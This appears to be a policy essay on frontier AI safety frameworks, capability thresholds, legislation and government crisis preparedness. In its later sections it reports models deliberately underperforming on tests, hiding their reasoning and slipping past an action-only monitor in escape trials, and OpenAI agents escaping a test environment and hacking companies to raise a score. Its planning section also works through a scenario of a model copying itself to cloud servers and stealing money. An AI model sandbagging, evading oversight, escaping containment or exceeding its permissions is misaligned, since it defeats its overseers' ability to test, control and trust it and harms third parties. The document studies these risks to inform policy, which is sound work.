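METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests frontier models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

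| Time to build the safeguard | Alarm level if the measure doubles every 7 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% of the dangerous level | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |

Biological skill has no such simple scale, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A developer that tests every three months should also add three months to *L*, since a model can pass the alarm level just after a test. At the faster pace, a safeguard that takes a year to prepare needs an alarm set at a tenth of the dangerous level, and many people would dismiss such an early warning as a false alarm.

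A developer that learns late that a model needs safeguards can keep it unreleased until they are finished, if it is willing to lose sales and perhaps its lead. This gives it extra time that the Environment Agency lacks, since the agency cannot hold back the sea while it builds a barrier. Delaying release protects only against misuse by customers, however. Thieves could still steal the model, and the company's own staff may already be using it.

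### Twelve companies, twelve sets of triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies of this kind in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write their own, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. Bengio and colleagues compare those twelve policies. These six show how much the policies differed at the end of 2025.

| Company | Dangers covered | Response at the higher levels |
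|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Halt development at "Critical" until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research; cyber under assessment | Stronger protection at level 3; higher levels not yet defined |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological | No release at "High"; stop development at "Critical" |
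| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, automated AI research | No public release without suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, advanced autonomy | Further review and safeguards |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Heightened safeguards, based on scores in public tests |

One company could therefore stop developing a model that another would only review further. The companies also use different tests. xAI uses public ones, which outsiders can easily check, but the questions may have been in the model's training data. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power put a number on acceptable risk, but few of the companies' frameworks do.

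Some variety among companies' policies is useful while nobody knows which tests work. In an account the Carnegie Endowment published when the approach was less than a year old, Karnofsky described the early policies as experiments that could lead to industry standards and then regulation. But a terrorist will look for the model with the weakest protection, so a careful company's safeguards achieve less if an equally capable model is available elsewhere with weaker ones.

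### What the law has added

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text it trained on, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

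The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, or change the threshold without a new Act. The duties began in August 2025. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

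A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers, say which they would find unacceptable, leave a safety margin and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is little compared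 with the revenue a company might lose by delaying a major model.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's.

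None of these laws sets a biological or cyber capability at which a company must stop. They leave that to the companies. SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the framework it has written, but the company can reduce that duty by writing a vaguer one.

### How SB 1047's cost line would have aged

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, shows why someone should have the power to change a number set in a statute. Legislators passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million would have risen only with inflation.

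The bill applied only if both conditions held. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the bill applies. If computing prices fall by 30%, the same training costs $97 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as dangerous.

The threshold also becomes outdated in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training leading models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Meanwhile, matching an existing model gets cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The following figures start both series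 at $100 million for illustration.

| Years after the line is set | Largest training run | Matching the first year's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $350 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $13 million |
| 3 | $4.3 billion | $4 million |

By the third year, a $100 million cost threshold covers models that cost one-fortieth as much as the largest one. It also misses any new model that is only as capable as the one that first worried legislators.

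In December 2024, three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The model came close to leading American ones on many tests. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 would overlook smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

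A threshold based on training operations avoids the problem of falling chip prices, but not the other problems. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation. Lawmakers still use these counts because a developer can calculate one before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet. The thresholds make sense for deciding whom to inspect, if the law lets a regulator change them quickly. Under SB 53, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can amend them.

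### May 2025: safeguards without proof

Anthropic applied its threshold for biological weapons on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%.

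A written plan is still far from a working weapon, and Anthropic said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out for the new one. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of content about dangerous biology. The company also limited how fast data could leave its computers, which would slow anyone trying to steal the model's weights. OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025, when it applied its biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent.

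This was a sensible way to handle the evidence dilemma. If the alarm was false, the safeguards would only have used some extra computing and frustrated some biologists, and the company could later relax the filters. The company had also been preparing the safeguards before it needed them.

Announcing a safeguard does not show that it works. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that no one there had noticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although it still called the risk low. An inspector who tested only the model's capabilities would not have found the gap.

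### November 2026: a threshold met on a forecast

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If models improve much faster, the people who test them and build safeguards have less time for each new generation.

The company's public report in August stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

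In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

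By then, METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it increasing over the next year.

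If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation at the two ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. A threshold of two is therefore well within the margin of error, and careful people could disagree about whether the company had reached it.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason to keep training methods secret, but the removal means the public has to trust METR's summary. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and controlled what it could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section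 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a review in October, though it removed nothing from that one.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's policy covers both observed and expected acceleration, and the company said it based its declaration on what it expected from future models.

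Acting on an expected speed-up gives more time to prepare, which matters if the safeguards take months. But it also relies on a forecast, which thresholds were meant to make unnecessary, and the company made this one itself using data that outsiders can't see. Here the forecast led the company to declare the threshold met sooner, but a more optimistic one could just as easily delay the next declaration. The evidence behind such forecasts therefore needs outside reviewers who can publish their disagreement, as METR did.

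### Models that outgrow their tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks to see whether a model can break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest network without human help in every completed run. That network had no planted way in, and both models did original security research to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

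The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. If a government had planned to start a year of work on its defences once a model beat the small network, it would have been about eight months into that work when a model beat the hardest one.

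The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber skills. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development at that level until its safeguards met a set standard. Deciding whether safeguards meet that standard requires judgement, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised outside audits of such decisions.

Tests also lose their value when every new model does well on them. The security blogger reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point by August 2026, which made the company less confident in its rating. Under the rule Anthropic applied in May 2025, this should lead to more caution, because a test that every model passes can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The lack of a harder test becomes a problem at the next level up. Once the safeguards are on, the old test can't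 show whether a model is slightly or far past the threshold, so somebody has to build a harder one first.

A falsely low score is more dangerous, because the method relies on low scores to rule out a capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

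Reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute said other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers can still train a model to try its hardest on a test, or give it better tools, but without reliable visible reasoning they have less evidence that a low score is genuine.

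### Companies that rewrite their own promises

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause training if the company could not make a more capable model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause alone and adopted a new version of the policy, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on.

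The new version also requires regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Much of what the public knows about the research threshold comes from these. But the promise to hold a model back was the protection against late warnings and slow safeguards, and a report can't replace it. Other companies have similar escape clauses. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. Karnofsky had suggested such a clause in 2024, to avoid handing the lead to the least careful developer.

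Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company to change a threshold that its model has technically crossed if the crossing looks harmless, and to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count.

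The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a useful test of whether standards have gradually slipped. It considers triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people. It argues that models have met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause, as they would have promised to do. But a trigger that seemed alarming in 2020 may have been badly chosen. Laboratory examples of deception, for instance, vary widely in how much danger they imply.

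Some rewriting is therefore healthy, as it was for the recombinant DNA rules and the Thames deadlines. But the scientists who wanted to do the DNA experiments did not have the final say, and NIH took public comments before changing the rules. SB 53 is weaker because it lets a large developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Requiring notice before the change, and barring changes to a threshold while a model is being tested against it, would make it harder to adjust a threshold to suit a test result.

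### Nobody has to respond together

No other developer had to test for the same thing or change its plans when Anthropic declared its research threshold met. Mengesha argues that companies have written their triggers for their own use and sorted them by type of danger, so nobody has agreed what to do when a problem involves more than one organisation or type of danger. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers without being able to improve itself further. The company, the firms that rent out computing and the government would all be involved, and might be discussing their plans together for the first time.

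Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty makes this worse. In these experiments, players can avoid a shared disaster if together they contribute enough money. Groups often succeed when they know how much is needed, but contributions collapse when the amount is uncertain, because each player doubts that the others will give enough for their own share to matter. AI companies are in a similar position, since they disagree about where the danger begins and can't see how their rivals would respond.

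Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses. A government body would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what point, and with what resources. The body would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies could post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

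No government has tried this for frontier AI, and companies have reasons to resist. A precise promise limits what they can do under pressure, and publishing it lets competitors predict how they will behave. Mengesha would let the authority keep the detailed filings confidential. The authority would also need to learn promptly when a trigger had been met, and few countries are ready for that. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

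## Frontier AI: what governments should build before they know which rules they need

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A government that receives a report like this needs people who can understand it, legal power to act and a plan for using that power. These take time to build, so officials have to start before they know which rules, if any, AI will need.

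### Four answers

Some people, including the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, argue for "permissionless innovation", in which officials do little more than enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. The main argument for this approach is that lawmakers often guess badly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) disagree with Thierer's conclusion but supply some of the evidence for this argument. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They add that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries kept burning dirtier fuels.

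Developers would still have to answer for the harm they cause. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, prefers product liability to a system of official approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. If an accident costs $1 trillion and the developer is worth $100 billion, victims can recover at most a tenth of the loss, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Bullock (2026) mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that includes compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which would partly fix this problem.

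Supporters of a pause want governments to restrict development now. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who does not know where the edge is. Häggström argues that slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 is not enough, and that the only safe choice is to stop (Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Winter and Bullock object that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Supporters of a pause answer that a treaty could bind other countries, and that inspectors could track the specialised chips that large models need.

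A third group would concentrate on making society harder to damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They doubt that anyone can keep powerful models from malicious users for long, so they would strengthen the systems that attackers might target. A hospital with up-to-date software and working backups is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI. Wildavsky favoured this kind of resilience, which fails if nobody can recover from the first disaster. Slow adoption by businesses also offers little protection against misuse, since a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears.

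Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a fourth answer, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later.

Much of the disagreement is about how much warning there will be. Supporters of a pause think a usable warning may come too late or never. Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller harms to come first and society to learn from them how to cope. Winter and Bullock worry that a warning will come and the government will be too poorly informed and staffed to use it. Their policy resembles the partial start in the opening chapter's example, which worked well only when most warnings were timely.

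### What radical optionality would pay for

The argument has four assumptions:

- AI could, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with so many military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Many people who reject the first assumption would still find the measures harmless, and few dispute the second. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD could not rule out either a plateau or an acceleration in AI progress by 2030. The fourth assumption is the reason to act now.

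Winter and Bullock would first have companies publish the information that is safe to publish and report the rest confidentially to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, covering the results of safety tests and the protection of model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Independent audits would then check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

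Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. California's SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks, but only if managing such risks is part of their job. An engineer on another team must rely on general state law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may not break any law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers.

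The government also needs to test models itself. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much funding. Winter and Bullock would also subsidise independent testers such as METR.

Delaying the release of a dangerous model helps little if thieves already have a copy, so Winter and Bullock also propose detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could then make a condition of federal grants and contracts.

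Hiring experts may be the hardest part of preparing. Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more experts than today's rules require, so that some are available when a crisis comes. Bullock points out that Meta has offered individual researchers pay packages worth more than a billion dollars, which no government can match. A cheaper possibility is a "reserve corps" of private experts who agree in advance to help in an emergency.

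Finally, agencies should be able to update the definitions that decide which companies and models a law covers. SB 1047's fixed cost threshold shows why. The EU's AI Act gives officials more freedom, but they can't change the fact that it regulates models rather than companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must meet all the duties that come with it.

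Winter and Bullock would also keep state laws in force until Congress has a replacement ready. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on most state AI regulation. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might have taken years to fill the gap the ban would have left. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly opposes any federal override of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

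These measures seem cheap compared with the harm they might prevent, but Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on them, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That argument would justify nearly any spending that might be useful. It also doesn't help an agency choose between fifty engineers and a secure testing centre when both need the same scarce specialists.

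### Capacity that invites use

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government that builds new capacity will find reasons to use it. They reply that reporting rules and skilled staff are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. The objection is still serious. In 1976 an American health official worried about how it would look to make a vaccine and leave it in the refrigerator, and a minister with a costly new AI agency may feel similar pressure to use it. A reader of Bullock's article suggested separating the decision to build capacity from the decision to use it, and thought the second would be harder. Winter and Bullock recommend rules that take effect when a stated trigger occurs, but they propose no triggers.

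Another objection is that flexible rules weaken democratic control. An agency can update a definition quickly because it does not need a vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much of this power Congress may give to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that there is a conflict, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to panic and do something drastic and undemocratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret military project.

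The most serious worry is deliberate abuse, which is why Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. They think the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign enemies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also admit that officials might need these powers in a real emergency.

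Their reply to the first objection looks weaker here, because it relies partly on the White House to supervise agencies, which doesn't protect against abuse that the White House directs. Another of Bullock's readers pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, an important technology regulator. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That could help, but somebody would have to decide which orders are illegal, and the systems would have to recognise them.

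### Planning for capabilities

Governments that accept the case for preparation still have to decide what to prepare first. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from defence and disaster planning that starts from what a government might have to do in many possible crises, rather than from which crisis is most likely.

The choice of crises can distort the result. In the 2000s American planners used 15 scenarios to work out what the country needed for emergencies, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing three yes-or-no features for each type of crisis and looking for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. For loss of control over an AI system, the features are whether few or many people have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether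 AI has started to improve itself. The other types are concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

A government capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing rented computing. For each capability, raters ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could do it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3.

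Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Suppose it does so on a Monday, using servers in two countries. The developer notices on Wednesday and tells the government. Over the next week, the copy steals money and rents more servers. One company has the capability, the harm is tangible, and the model hasn't improved itself. The following ratings are invented.

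| Capability | Needed? | Possible without preparation? | Essential? | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge and bring the others together | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Order cloud companies to cut off the copy | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Act jointly with the other country | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnect whole data centres | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 |
| Shut down the developer's public service | No | – | – | – | – |

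Raters judge each action as of the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and want to act, and the action could reach its target. The copy needs to be cut off from Monday, but the government doesn't learn this until Wednesday, so raters judge the order to cut it off as of Wednesday. Shutting down the public service fails the first question because the company has not released this model.

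The choice of capabilities then depends on the decision rule. A no-regret rule selects anything that is needed, has an effect of at least 2 and has side effects no worse than 2, which means the first three. A rule that counts only decisive actions requires an effect of 3, with the same limit on side effects, and selects only the order to cloud companies. A rule that allows no harm to bystanders requires side effects of 1 and selects the lead agency and joint action. None of these rules selects disconnecting whole data centres, which would also cut off hospitals and banks.

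The preparation column shows where to spend. Officials could name a lead agency on the day, but to issue the order to cloud companies they must already have a legal power, a current list of contacts and a way to identify which customer is the model. Joint action needs an existing agreement with the other country. Planners repeat the exercise for every scenario and count how often each capability passes each rule.

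Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so their results are illustrative. Twelve of the 13 usually needed preparation. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, bringing institutions together passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use passed most often, in 32%.

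If most rules continue to rank capabilities in the same order, governments could start work before they agree on how much risk to accept. But the rankings may be similar partly because of the method, since nearly all the rules require an effect of at least 2. The rankings also depend on the choice of scenarios, because weighting scenarios equally favours the capabilities that the most common kinds require.

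Another provisional finding is that 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential in some loss-of-control scenarios. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them would work. A government that had prepared ten of the 12 might be little better off than one that had prepared none, which weakens the case for a cheap partial start. Biological scenarios had few essential capabilities, and governments could improvise more of the response because they already have institutions for such emergencies.

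The method also doesn't specify when to start building an expensive capability. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend reviewing the scenarios whenever agreed signposts change. The United States did not review its scenarios from the 2000s in this way, and they continued to shape its list of needs long after the threats had changed.

### Britain's two assessments

Britain already uses both approaches. Its National Security Risk Assessment scores dangers by likelihood and impact. The public risk register, which ranked influenza first for years, is based on this assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or expect to arise more than two years ahead.

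The two-year horizon probably excludes more AI risks than the likelihood floor does. Suppose officials think an AI disaster can't happen in the next two years but has a 5% chance of happening in each year after that. The annual chance would then be 5,000 times the floor, but the disaster would still fall outside the horizon. If hiring and legislation take three years, the government would start work too late even if its estimate were right. The public register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, rather than as a possible sudden emergency.

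The newer National Capabilities Assessment examines what the government could do in a crisis. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find faults in the results. The assessment doesn't require an estimate of how likely an AI disaster is, but it tests readiness for AI only if somebody supplies AI scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues found that no department is responsible for working out what Britain would need in an AI crisis.

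In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five possible worlds for 2030, ranging from slow progress to rapid take-off. Every scenario in the Mengesha library could occur in at least two of them, though few fit the slowest world. Officials could therefore use the scenarios without first deciding which world is most likely.

### Plans, exercises and emergency powers

The United States has a plan for cyber emergencies that could cover some AI incidents. It dates from 2016, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a draft update in December 2024. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) explains the plan's six severity levels, which run from white (unconfirmed or insignificant incidents) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives). Under the draft, a coordination group would run the federal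 response, the FBI would pursue the attacker and CISA would help the victims.

This arrangement suits an attack by people using AI, but it is less clear how it would apply to an escaped model that has not yet damaged anything. Officials could put such a model anywhere on the scale, depending on what they expected it to do next, and arresting its developer would not stop it. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both published work on AI emergencies in 2025, including an outline of a plan for loss of control, but the outline does not give any official the authority to act.

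In 2024 CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies, then published a voluntary guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. Chatham House, a British think tank, found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built their networks of contacts during the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance and checking that it has working contacts with AI developers and allied governments. Both steps cost little and would be useful in most of the scenarios they consider.

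Legal powers vary by country. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but a recall does not reach stolen or escaped copies. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them, which makes the power easier to reverse than most. Ministers did not use it even during Covid-19, so nobody knows how well it would work against a computer program. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

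### Benefits that start automatically

Job losses from AI would be a slower emergency, and governments already have good data on unemployment. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed wage insurance and capital accounts, among other measures (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A legislature could pass such a scheme now and have it begin when an economic indicator reaches a threshold.

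The United States has had a scheme of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme gives unemployed workers up to 13 more weeks of support when unemployment in their state is high enough, without a new vote in Congress. Under the basic trigger, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must be at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. A state with a rate of 5.5%, up from an average of 4.5%, qualifies because its rate is 122% of that average.

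The second condition works badly when unemployment rises slowly. If the rate goes from 5% to 5.5% to 6% over three years, it ends at only 114% of the previous two years' average, and the extra weeks never start. In addition, former office workers who take low-paid jobs do not count as unemployed. A trigger designed for AI would also have to track wages and job changes, and need a threshold that a gradual decline could reach.

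### The dispute over pacing

A week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Like Winter and Bullock's proposals, this would preserve an option.

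The signatories turned to government because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on while the others wait. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a joint pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, alongside any government action.

Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and on 30 November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and said it might lengthen it. It also delayed the start of training for its next model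 by at least six weeks, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Since October 2025 he has also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objects to a threshold for safety rules of 10²⁵ training operations. Leading models use about 100 times as many, so the rules would also cover smaller developers, for whom compliance is a heavier burden.

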